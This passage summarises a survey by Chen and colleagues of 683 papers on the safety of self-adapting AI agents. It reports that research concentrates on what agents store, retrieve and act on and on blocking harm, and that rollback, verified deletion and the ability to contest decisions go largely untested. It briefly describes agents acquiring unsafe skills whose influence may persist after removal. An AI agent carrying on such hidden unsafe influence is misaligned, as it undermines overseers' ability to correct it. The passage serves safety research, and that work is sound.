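Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found that research concentrates on what an agent stores, retrieves and acts on, and on blocking harm where it appears. Little evidence exists on repairing descendants or on how an agent behaves once it starts adapting again.

The survey also compares twelve groups of benchmarks and defence studies. Ten directly tested whether unsafe behaviour became visible. None directly tested rollback, verified deletion or a user's ability to challenge a decision, though two partly covered rollback and two partly covered deletion. Chen and colleagues selected these groups for comparison, so the counts don't estimate how common such tests are across the field.

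One reason for the gap is that recovery is harder to demonstrate than an attack. A single successful run shows that an attack can work, but demonstrating recovery requires checking every place from which the harmful influence could return. Even SafeEvolve, which edits and retires unsafe skills, was tested only on the active skills. Agents did not retrieve the retired skills again in the runs that checked for it, but nobody traced what other parts of the agents had already learned from those skills.
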